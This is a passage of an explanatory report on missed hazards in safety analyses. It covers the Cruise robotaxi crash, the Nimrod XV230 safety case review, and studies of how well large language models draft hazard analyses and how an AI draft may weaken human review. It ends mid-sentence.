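Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car moved because of how its software chose a response to a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that this choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

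The software worked out where the impact was from the object's last tracked position before contact. The woman was lying close to the front of the car, where the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. So the software placed her at the side of the car, recorded a side impact and selected a pull-over manoeuvre. Pulling over was safe only if she was beside the car and clear of it. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

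The second error was in the car's map, which had the edge of the outermost lane wrong. The car was already in that lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, and with a correct map it might have stayed still despite the mistake about the impact. It finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. One of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

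Cruise's engineers had avoided one of Uber's problems. Their collision software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, so it made no difference that the car had lost track of what it was hitting. But they apparently had no similarly cautious rule for when the car was unsure where an object was.

The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the term overstates how safe this state is, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be underneath. He also thinks the car should wait briefly for remote staff. Cruise's contractors in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving.

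A car that waits can also block traffic or an ambulance, and Cruise had already faced strong criticism for stranded cars and for getting in the way of emergency crews. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor knock from another vehicle. Koopman agrees that cars should generally leave traffic lanes quickly, but thinks the situation after a collision is too uncertain for this. His argument is convincing for collisions with people, where waiting a minute usually does far less harm than a wrong move. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

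It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact, but thought that a human driver could not have reacted in time. Koopman replies that companies promote these cars for their fast reactions. He also objects that the car sped up earlier, while she was crossing its lane, and did not treat a collision a few feet away as a warning. According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

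Cruise recalled the software on all 950 units and estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in about three years.

Outsiders cannot check whether this hazard was in Cruise's analysis, because the company has not published the analysis and Exponent's report is heavily redacted. The car's behaviour suggests that nobody had planned for a case in which a person was under the front of the car but the software placed them at its side. Alternatively, someone may have considered this case and judged it too unlikely to matter. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports show Cruise as favourably as possible.

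### What the omissions share

When the designers had not provided for a situation, the system or its analysis substituted a value for the missing one. AECL's fault tree in effect gave programming errors a probability of zero. Uber's software treated an object with no tracking history as stationary, and Cruise's used the last position it had for the woman. Later steps relied on these values as if someone had established them. All three values made the danger look smaller or further away than it was.

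Experience did little to correct these errors. Before the San Francisco crash, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. If such collisions happened on average once every 10 million miles, the chance of seeing none in five million was 61%, and if they happened once every 100 million miles, it was 95%. A clean record was therefore likely whether or not the software had this flaw. AECL's record was misleading, because the older machine's interlocks had hidden the fault.

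The necessary knowledge was within reach in these cases, whereas Downer argues that it was beyond anyone's reach for the cracks in the Aloha Airlines fuselage. AECL had built interlocks into the Therac-20, and Uber's trainers rehearsed for people crossing in the wrong place, so a search through each company's older designs and training material might have turned up both hazards. Cruise's hazard was harder to identify because the exact sequence was so unusual that a list of scenarios could easily have left it out. But its engineers only had to ask what the car should do after hitting a person if it could not be sure where that person was. They could have asked this without foreseeing that a Nissan would throw someone across a lane.

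## Why do expert reviewers miss errors in safety analyses?

Several of the flawed analyses described so far passed a review. Project partners at several levels accepted the unprotected variable on Ariane 5, for example, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX. It is usually hard to tell from the public record what the reviewers read and asked, but the loss of a British military aircraft is an exception.

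RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. The fault was in the fuel and hot-air systems and did not involve automation. The accident is relevant here because *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the Nimrod's defective safety case and its approval in unusual detail.

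### How the Nimrod safety case was approved

On the RAF's Nimrod XV230, a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees ran through the bottom of a bay that also held fuel pipes. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, the duct allowed crews to shut down engines in flight and restart them with hot air from another engine. The Haddon-Cave Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design decisions. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 it added an air-conditioning pack that used hot air, and in about 1989 it made air-to-air refuelling permanent. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the hot pipework. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system.

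In September 2002 new regulations required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The two percentages overlap because some hazards, including the fire hazard from the duct (H73), had both labels.

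At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems implied that it had finished the job and deliberately withheld the number of hazards still open. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

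The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reports that the team's leader later said they had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", but he thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 had also been a warning. BAE Systems accepted that it had not followed its own procedures properly and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

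The Nimrod safety case listed hazard H73 and labelled its assessment as unfinished, although Haddon-Cave writes that the safety case "missed the key dangers". Anyone who checked the reports for unfinished work could have found H73. Nimrod is therefore strong evidence that people can approve a safety case without reviewing it, but weaker evidence about what a careful reviewer would miss.

### What a careful reader can still miss

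According to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod safety case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay. This error was harder to see because an omission leaves no entry to question. To notice one, a reviewer has to redo part of the hazard analysis, which takes time and specialist knowledge. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues) describes the review of safety arguments as manual work that needs expensive expertise.

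The way analysts divide up a system can hide a hazard even from a reader who checks every line. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, written for QinetiQ, explain that fault trees and failure modes analyses usually follow a system's functions and often assume that different systems cannot affect each other. For example, moving fuel and supplying hot air are separate functions, so they may appear in separate analyses. Both analyses can be correct and still miss the danger of putting a fuel pipe next to a hot air pipe. A zonal analysis looks for this kind of hazard by going through the aircraft one compartment at a time, though Jones and Wilson add that it will not find every hazard by itself.

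Assumptions can also be scattered through a very long document. Haddon-Cave complains that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Some safety cases use goal structuring notation, a diagram that breaks the main claim of safety into smaller claims and links each to its evidence. Haddon-Cave has seen some that were yards long. He also cites a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about diagrams that include the claim that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the situation is more complicated. On the Nimrod, a reviewer who stopped at such a claim would not have learned that hazard H73 was open.

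A later design change can make an analysis out of date without anyone reopening it, as happened with MCAS. On the Nimrod, the duct was already about 20 years old when permanent refuelling gave fuel another way to reach it. A reviewer who checks only whether the new equipment works may not think to look at the old duct.

Reviewers may also expect to approve the document. The people working on the Nimrod safety case widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. But much of that record dated from before the aircraft had permanent refuelling equipment and before the RAF began using it more heavily in the late 1990s.

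Haddon-Cave wants to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that people look for reasons to doubt a system's safety instead of assuming it. A new name alone seems unlikely to achieve much. He takes more practical advice from Kelly and John McDermid, also at York, who want the document to argue that the risks are under control and to identify where they are not. A reviewer would then expect some unfinished work and could ask why if the document listed none.

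Auditors do not necessarily ask such questions. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Such an audit can confirm that an organisation held every meeting and signed every form, and could have done so for much of the Nimrod's safety case.

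Having several reviewers adds little protection if they share the same beliefs or rely on each other. For the Nimrod, the customer (the ministry's team) and the independent adviser (QinetiQ) both accepted the manufacturer BAE Systems' account of its own work, so their approvals added little to the manufacturer's own. In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave says meetings need a "Mr Awkward at the back of the room", but such a person will have trouble asking the right question without having read the report.

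Haddon-Cave also recommends that the armed forces write their own safety cases and closely involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. None of the operators or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew it existed. But the evidence for keeping the work in-house is mixed. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "entirely outsourced", but according to the Review's summary, the ministry's own team carried out the last phase and rated H73 "Tolerable". Involving the operators might have helped more, since they knew how the aircraft behaved in service. Even they might not have reported a problem, though, because fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had come to seem normal.

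### Safety work that cannot reveal a problem

The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that raises confidence but cannot reveal problems. The Nimrod sign-off fits this description. QinetiQ approved a report without opening it, so its approval reassured the ministry but could not have revealed an error in the report.

Suppose that 10 out of every 100 safety analyses contain a serious error. A careful reviewer approves the 90 sound ones, catches eight of the flawed ones and misses two, so about 2% of the approved analyses (2 of 92) are flawed. A reviewer who signs everything unread approves all 100, and 10% of those are flawed. The signature does not show which kind of review took place, and a manager who assumes a careful review when the analysis was signed unread will underestimate the risk of a serious error by a factor of nearly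 five.

A review or test that cannot detect one problem may still reveal others. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, could show whether the control column was too heavy to hold, but not whether the alerts omitted from the simulation would distract the pilots. Before any review or test, it is useful to ask what result would lead someone to change the design. If nobody can name one, the review or test may still satisfy a regulation, but it should not increase confidence that the system is safe.

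This is difficult in practice. The Nimrod's reviewers could have named a suitable result, such as a catastrophic hazard still marked "Open", and still have missed it by not looking for it. Reviewers also will not ask about an important hazard if they have not thought of it.

### What two reviewers found in the same documents

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, give some idea of how much one reviewer finds that another does not. Two of them separately read three published safety cases, or parts of them, and marked faulty reasoning. They then compared notes and agreed on which of their comments identified genuine fallacies. Subtracting the duplicates from their counts gives these figures:

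| Safety case | Reviewer A only | Reviewer B only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing of aircraft over Europe | 11 | 14 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Single air traffic system for Europe | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| All three | 19 | 18 | 8 | 45 |

The two reviewers had only 8 of the 45 fallacies in common, or 18%. The overlap is low partly because one faulty inference appeared 15 times in the first safety case, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. If those 15 count as one, the total falls to 31, of which the reviewers had five or six in common, still below 20%.

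The aircraft-spacing case, for example, included four statements to support the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one was relevant. The others were that someone had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training would work. In the case for a single air traffic system, the argument went from safety within each region to safety across Europe but left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

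Both reviewers noticed the missing handovers, so readers can sometimes spot an omission. The reviewers did worse on the five fallacies in the three safety cases that they classed as leaving out key evidence, since each was noticed by only one reviewer.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, borrows a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If few of the second catch have tags, the lake probably holds many fish that nobody has caught. The formula is

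estimated total = (number in first catch × number in second catch) ÷ number in both.

Bloomfield tried this method on two lists of possible weaknesses in a safety case, but called his figures "not meaningful" and offered them only to illustrate the approach. The estimates below need the same caution. Reviewer A found 27 fallacies and reviewer B found 26, with 8 in common, so the estimated total is 27 × 26 ÷ 8, or about 88. If the repeated inference counts only once, the estimate is between 50 and 60, and the number they found is 31. Either way, the two reviewers together would have missed roughly 40% to 50% of the fallacies.

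The formula assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that every fallacy was equally easy to find. If both tended to notice the obvious ones, the true total would be higher than the estimate. It would be lower if they mostly differed in what they considered worth marking, which is plausible because reviewer A had more training in logic. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither reviewer could have recognised, such as a false belief that their whole industry shares.

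This study also provides only limited evidence about hazard analyses. Two of the safety cases were preliminary, and the researchers had chosen all three because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. The researchers judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and a bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Leveson and Thomas's comparisons of STPA with older methods are more relevant, but they do not show how many hazards were missed by both STPA and the older methods.

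Greenwell and colleagues then listed 33 fallacies for reviewers to look for. One is to conclude that no other hazards exist because nobody has evidence of any, without saying how hard anyone looked. They left out fallacies that involve deliberate deception because they assumed that safety arguments do not contain them. That assumption may be reasonable for the text of an argument. But the Nimrod's reviewers also relied on what BAE Systems told them at meetings, where the company deliberately withheld how much work remained, and a checklist for faulty logic would not have helped them detect this.

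### How often does review succeed?

Defenders of review can reply that these accidents were selected because review failed. When a reviewer finds a missing hazard in a draft, the analyst adds it, the designers deal with it, and the public usually never hears of it. Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

Investigators cannot tell from accidents alone how well reviewers catch errors. Imagine 1,000 analyses that each contain a serious error, and suppose that one in 50 of the errors that reviewers miss later causes an accident. If reviewers catch 950 of the errors, one accident follows. If they catch only 500, ten follow. In both situations, investigators will find that reviewers missed the error in every accident they examine. To distinguish good review from poor review, they would also need to count the errors that reviewers caught.

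A lack of accidents does not show that review works, because an error that has not yet caused harm leaves the same accident record as one that a reviewer has removed. The Nimrod's duct was in place for about 37 years before the fire, and the aircraft had an approved safety case for at least the last year of that time.

Researchers could measure reviewers' success directly by planting known errors in safety analyses and counting how many the reviewers find. Greenwell and colleagues planned similar controlled trials, in which students and professional engineers would judge whether safety arguments were fallacious, some with the list and some without it. The detection rate in such trials would probably be higher than in real reviews, because the reviewers would know that their work was being checked and the experimenters could plant only the kinds of error they had already thought of.

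## What errors do AI systems make when they write safety analyses?

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now draft some of the safety documents that engineers used to write alone. They work far faster than people, but tests have found that their drafts miss hazards and assign wrong ratings, as human analyses do, and also contain a few mistakes that a human analyst would be unlikely to make.

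### Where AI already drafts safety documents

The US Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool had produced 208 pages of a reactor licence application in one day, work that would normally take a team of people four to six weeks. The tool, Everstar's Gordian, converted existing safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the form that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires for licence applications. Specialists had already written the source documents, so Gordian had to reorganise their findings but did not have to look for hazards itself.

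An expert then checked the draft and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", or first draft, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The department considered it a strength that Gordian flagged information missing from the source documents. But Gordian did not always distinguish a safety limit, which the plant must never pass, from an operating range, where it normally runs. If a draft gave the limit as the top of the normal range, operators could follow it and have no margin left.

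In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough." At a demonstration for staff, Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one attendee recalled that the text of the rule itself was missing. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished rule for the FAA. Regulations specify what manufacturers' hazard analyses must cover, so one error in a rule could affect a whole industry.

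WorkSafeNB, the workplace safety regulator in New Brunswick, Canada, has seen faulty AI-written documents from ordinary workplaces. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) describes the regulator's September advisory about them. Some documents cited American standards or the laws of other provinces, and some left out hazards specific to the workplace. WorkSafeNB did not ban AI use, but reminded employers that they remain responsible for the documents.

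### Reporting known facts: the Idaho study

At Idaho National Laboratory, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues had a Microsoft tool write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis (*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, 2026). The chapter described DOME, a test building for small reactors, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside. The tool ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because a newer generation had not yet been approved for the government's secure cloud.

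The tool used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software cuts the source documents into chunks, finds the chunks that best match each request and passes them to the model to write from. The sources included design descriptions, a hazards evaluation and a failure modes and effects analysis. As with Gordian, people had already found the hazards, and the model mainly had to report them correctly.

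For one section, on the facility's major structures, the researchers gave the same prompt to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through their chatbots. They scored each result from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| Measure | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical semantics | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
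| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

According to the design document, the containment building may leak at most 5,500 cubic centimetres of air per second at the test pressure. The Microsoft tool gave the limit as 10,500, which none of the sources supports. If a tester relied on that draft, a building that leaked 8,000 would pass, even though that is 45% above the real limit.

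GPT-5.2 gave the right leak limit but did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when a measurement such as power or temperature goes out of bounds. This omission is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong number, which the reviewer can find by checking the source.

Claude described the protection system and all four parts of the cooling system, and cited a document and section for each technical fact. Its perfect score is impressive but covers only one section of one chapter, and the researchers had no approved document in the same format to compare Claude's text with. The passage they quote as an example of good technical detail describes two-out-of-four voting, in which two of four channels must agree before the reactor shuts down, but lists only three channels. Sinha Roy and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch, which may come from the source design,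 but an engineer would want to resolve it before signing the document.

The researchers also varied the Microsoft tool's retrieval settings, and the errors changed. When the tool could use chunks that matched the request only loosely, it added features such as a secondary control centre, which many nuclear plants have but which had no clear basis in these sources. When it could use only the closest matches, it invented less but also left out true details, such as the wind and snow loads the building must bear. These patterns are tentative because the researchers mostly tried each setting once, and the same model can give different text each time.

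Nuclear safety analysts then read the whole chapter that the Microsoft tool had written. It included an emergency core cooling system and control by boric acid, which belong to other types of reactor. If an analysis lists an emergency cooling system that the reactor doesn't have, it counts on a barrier that doesn't exist. The chapter also mentioned an output of 600 megawatts, but DOME can only take reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It contained few numbers and no tables, partly because the retrieval software could not read tables or images in the sources. In places the tool had left in fragments of its AI agents' conversation, including remarks about how the writing was going.

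Despite these problems, the analysts considered the chapter an acceptable first draft and expected it to halve the time needed to write the document, but nobody timed the work. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2025) call savings of up to 50% in both drafting and review a "potential" in the project's plan, which has the same title. The estimate is plausible for the layout and routine description, which take up much of a document like this. It's less certain for the safety content, because reviewers have to find errors like the wrong leak limit, and how well they do that with AI-written text is a separate question.

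Some faults probably had simple causes. People who were not nuclear safety specialists had written the prompts, the tool's whole-document check was not working, and GPT-4o was already due for retirement. Neither GPT-5.2 nor Claude gave the wrong leak limit, which suggests that better models make fewer such errors.

### Finding hazards that nobody has listed

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could work out what might go wrong in a plant, which is harder than copying a leak limit from a design document. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini, the same diagram of pipes and instruments, asked each for a complete HAZOP worksheet, and compared the results with a worksheet prepared by experts.

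All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, and at those rates a worksheet of that length would contain 6 to 13 valid ones. Similarity can be high even when most scenarios are invalid because HAZOP worksheets repeat a small vocabulary. "Valve fails open" and "valve fails closed" share most of their words, but they can describe opposite hazards. A manager who saw only the similarity score would badly overestimate the quality of the analysis.

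The models also suggested few safeguards other than procedures, such as instructions for staff. Procedures are often necessary, but an analysis that depends on them leaves the operator to deal with hazards that a relief valve or an interlock could control. The models are fast and cost very little to run, in one case about a cent per worksheet. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, but the study had too little industrial data to check the rows against.

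STPA, the method that looks for unsafe control actions, is difficult in a different way because each step builds on the one before. After listing an unsafe control action, for example, the analyst has to work out what could cause it. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and a second method that also studies how the parts of a system interact. Both chatbots failed to follow up on their own earlier answers or to treat the system as a whole.

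One way to try to reduce omissions is to ask a model the same question several times and combine the answers. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) tested this for STPA, where a single missing unsafe control action can leave a critical risk unexamined. As the number of queries grew, a smaller share of the items in the combined list was correct. Further queries to check each item removed some of the false ones. The engineer still has to choose between a short list that may omit a hazard and a long one that takes more work to check.

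*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on LLMs in safety engineering, published between 2023 and 2026, and found much the same weaknesses. In the studies that relied mainly on prompts, the models quickly produced useful suggestions but missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, left assumptions unstated and proposed weak safeguards. Many of the studies used public examples that may have been in the models' training data, so the results could overstate how well the models would do on a confidential new design.

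In November 2023, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 to analyse consumer products for *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, and 13 safety professionals rated the results. About 79% of their assessments rated the completeness of its lists of failures good or better, but about 70% rated its likelihood numbers fair or poor. The lists also had gaps. For example, one assessor pointed out that the analysis of a fire extinguisher did not mention the pressure vessel. A much larger test in 2026 found that newer models were also poor at rating hazards.

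### Rating car hazards: the SAFARI test

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 real cases from carmakers' hazard analyses, all about cars producing drive force when they should not. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers rate each case for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises in normal driving) and controllability. A fixed table turns the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) or, where no special safety requirements apply, QM (quality management). Certified engineers made the original ratings. Two more engineers checked each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

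The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. They gave each model three solved examples before each case. In a second round, they also asked each model to write out its reasoning before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

The main score was macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers in that class that are right, with recall, the share of the true cases that the model finds:

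F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are QM, 10 are ASIL A, 6 are ASIL B and 4 are ASIL C. A model that always answers "QM" is right 80% of the time. Its F1 is 0.89 for QM (2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ 1.8) but zero for the other three classes, so its macro-F1 is only 0.22.

GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL macro-F1 in the test, at 0.261. It chose the correct class in 41.5% of cases, but its macro-F1 was lower because that measure gives every class equal weight and it did badly on some of them. A program that applied a few fixed rules scored 0.171 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, the program beat 13 of the 18, although its only rule was that a case was hard to control if the car had no driver or the other road user was within a set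 distance.

Asking the models to reason step by step made the most dangerous error much more common:

| Result | Examples only | Examples and step-by-step prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Cases needing an ASIL that the models rated QM | 14.9% | 41.0% |
| ASIL C cases that the models rated QM | 10.8% | 39.2% |
| Correct ASIL class, GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 21.4% |
| Correct ASIL class, Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 53.3% |

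ASIL C was the strictest class in the dataset. The first two rows pool all nine models. The last row shows why overall accuracy can mislead. One model's accuracy more than doubled under the prompt that nearly tripled false QM ratings across the group. This is probably because the dataset contains many true QM cases, so a model that answers QM more often is right more often but also misses more of the hazards that need an ASIL rating. Step-by-step prompting did help eight of the nine models estimate how quickly a car must react to a fault.

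Wu and colleagues trace the errors to two main weaknesses. One is context omission, in which a model describes the hazard but leaves out a circumstance that affects the risk. In one case, the engineers described a car that accelerates unexpectedly on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and gave no distance. It may not have been given the slope, which is missing from the scenario printed in the paper, but it was given the distance. Most models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events was 0.20. The low score is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the models generally described hazardous events well.

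The second weakness is in rating controllability, the same kind of judgement that Boeing got wrong about its pilots. In the paper's example, a car slowing from 40 km/h at a junction begins to drive itself forward while a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers rated this C1, meaning nearly all drivers could avoid harm, which gave ASIL B. The model's rating was C3, the hardest class to control, which gave ASIL D.

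A rough calculation shows why that choice matters. Assume that the fault makes the car gain 1 metre per second every second until the driver brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared. A driver who reacts in one second will stop after about 24 metres, with 9 metres to spare, but one who takes two seconds will hit the person at about 29 km/h. Most drivers who are already slowing down would probably stop in time, so C3 looks too severe. But some would not, so it would also be wrong to assume that everyone will.

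In that example the model overstated the hazard, which leads to unnecessary cost, whereas the false QM ratings understate hazards. The paper does not break down the false QM ratings by whether the error was in controllability, severity or exposure, but an overly optimistic controllability rating can produce one by itself.

The results apply to one type of malfunction, and newer models have since replaced those in the test. The prompts contained only three examples and a short format instruction, so a tool that also supplied a company's own rating rules might do better. Engineers were not asked to rate the cases from scratch and scored in the same way. The 90% agreement suggests they would score far above 0.261, but those engineers were checking existing ratings, which is easier.

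### From a false QM to a missing test

Suppose a carmaker uses an LLM to draft the analysis of a new electric car, including the junction case. The LLM gives the same severity and exposure ratings that the engineers would have chosen, but it rates controllability as C0 (controllable in general) on the grounds that the driver already has a foot on the brake and will always stop in time. The table then gives QM instead of ASIL B.

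With an ASIL B rating, the engineers would have had to write a safety goal, such as "the car shall not produce drive force that the driver has not requested", and set a time limit for the car to react to a fault. From that goal they would have derived a requirement for a separate software check that compares the force the driver requests with the force the motor delivers and cuts the power if they differ. The standard does not require a safety goal for a hazard rated QM, so nobody writes the requirement for this check.

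Because the test plan follows the requirements, it also leaves out the test for the separate check. That test would have fed a false command to the motor and measured how long the car took to cut the power. An auditor who traces every requirement to a test will find no gap, and the car will pass all its tests and go on sale without the check.

A real HARA offers some protection against this because engineers examine the same malfunction in many situations, and the safety goal takes the strictest class assigned to any of them. One false QM doesn't lower the goal's class if another situation gets the right rating. If three situations each need the same ASIL and the model's errors are independent, a model would rate all three QM about 0.3% of the time at the lower error rate in the SAFARI test, and about 7% of the time at the higher rate.

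The errors in an AI-written hazard analysis may well not be independent. A model could apply the same wrong assumption, such as that drivers always brake in time, to every row of the table. Comparing rows would not reveal this common-cause error. An engineer could catch it more easily by asking for the assumption behind each controllability rating and testing that assumption with ordinary drivers.

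### Has an AI-written analysis caused an accident?

None of these studies, announcements or warnings describes an accident that investigators have traced to an AI-written safety analysis. This is only weak evidence that such analyses are safe, because the reactor documents were trials and nobody used the SAFARI answers to build a car. Where companies rely on AI drafts, an error could stay hidden for years, as the danger from the Nimrod's duct did.

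Investigators might also find it hard to establish that AI was responsible. Gangopadhyay and colleagues mention TruDi, a surgical navigation system whose maker had added AI functions. Reports of wrong positions and injured patients followed, but they did not identify the AI as the cause. The role of AI could be even harder to trace when it wrote the hazard analysis, because the product itself may contain no AI and the only name on the document may be that of the engineer who edited the draft and signed it.

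## Would human reviewers catch an error in an AI-written analysis?

An engineer who signs an AI-written hazard analysis takes responsibility for its mistakes, including any hazards it omits. Reviewers overlook omissions even in analyses that people write. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an AI draft makes this worse, so an engineer who starts from one may find fewer hazards than when working alone.

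### How a draft could narrow the search

Siddique gives the example of a robot that looks after elderly people at home. An AI system trained on general robotics literature might sort the hazards into mechanical failures and collisions, and leave out what happens when a person with dementia doesn't understand the robot's warnings.

An engineer who reviews this draft will tend to think in its categories. Checking the listed hazards will take up most of the time, because that job has a clear end and the search for missing hazards does not. If the engineer does think of a hazard that the draft lacks, its absence becomes a reason to doubt it. Meanwhile, managers who have watched the AI produce a draft in minutes may shorten the schedule. Siddique gives each effect a number:

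| Effect | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.8 | The engineer can still think of 80% of the possible hazards |
| Attention | 0.3 | 30% of the effort goes into looking for missing hazards |
| Doubt | 0.7 | The engineer keeps 70% of the hazards that the AI did not list |
| Schedule | 0.6 | The engineer gets 24 hours instead of 40 |

Multiplied together, these leave the engineer with about a tenth of the usual ability to find what the AI missed. If *A* is the share of hazards that the AI finds, *H* the share that the engineer would find alone, and *s* the product of the four values, then

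share found = A + (1 − A) × s × H.

Siddique assumes that the AI finds 65% of the hazards and the engineer 85%. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or about 68%. Out of 100 hazards, the AI lists 65 and the engineer adds three, although the engineer would have found 85 alone. If the draft had no effect on the engineer, the two together would find about 95.

### Testing the formula

Siddique says the four values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The value for attention lowers the total the most. It assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as much, which is doubtful because engineers probably find the obvious hazards early. If an engineer instead finds the same fraction of the remaining hazards in each hour, the total rises from 68% to about 71%, which is still well below 85%.

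The formula also assumes that the engineer never deletes a correct entry and that the AI's misses are unrelated to the engineer's. If both miss the same obscure hazards, the actual total would be lower. The formula also ignores false entries, which take up time and can make the real ones harder to find.

Siddique states that the AI must find at least 74% of the hazards for AI-first review to do no harm. The paper's own condition gives a different figure:

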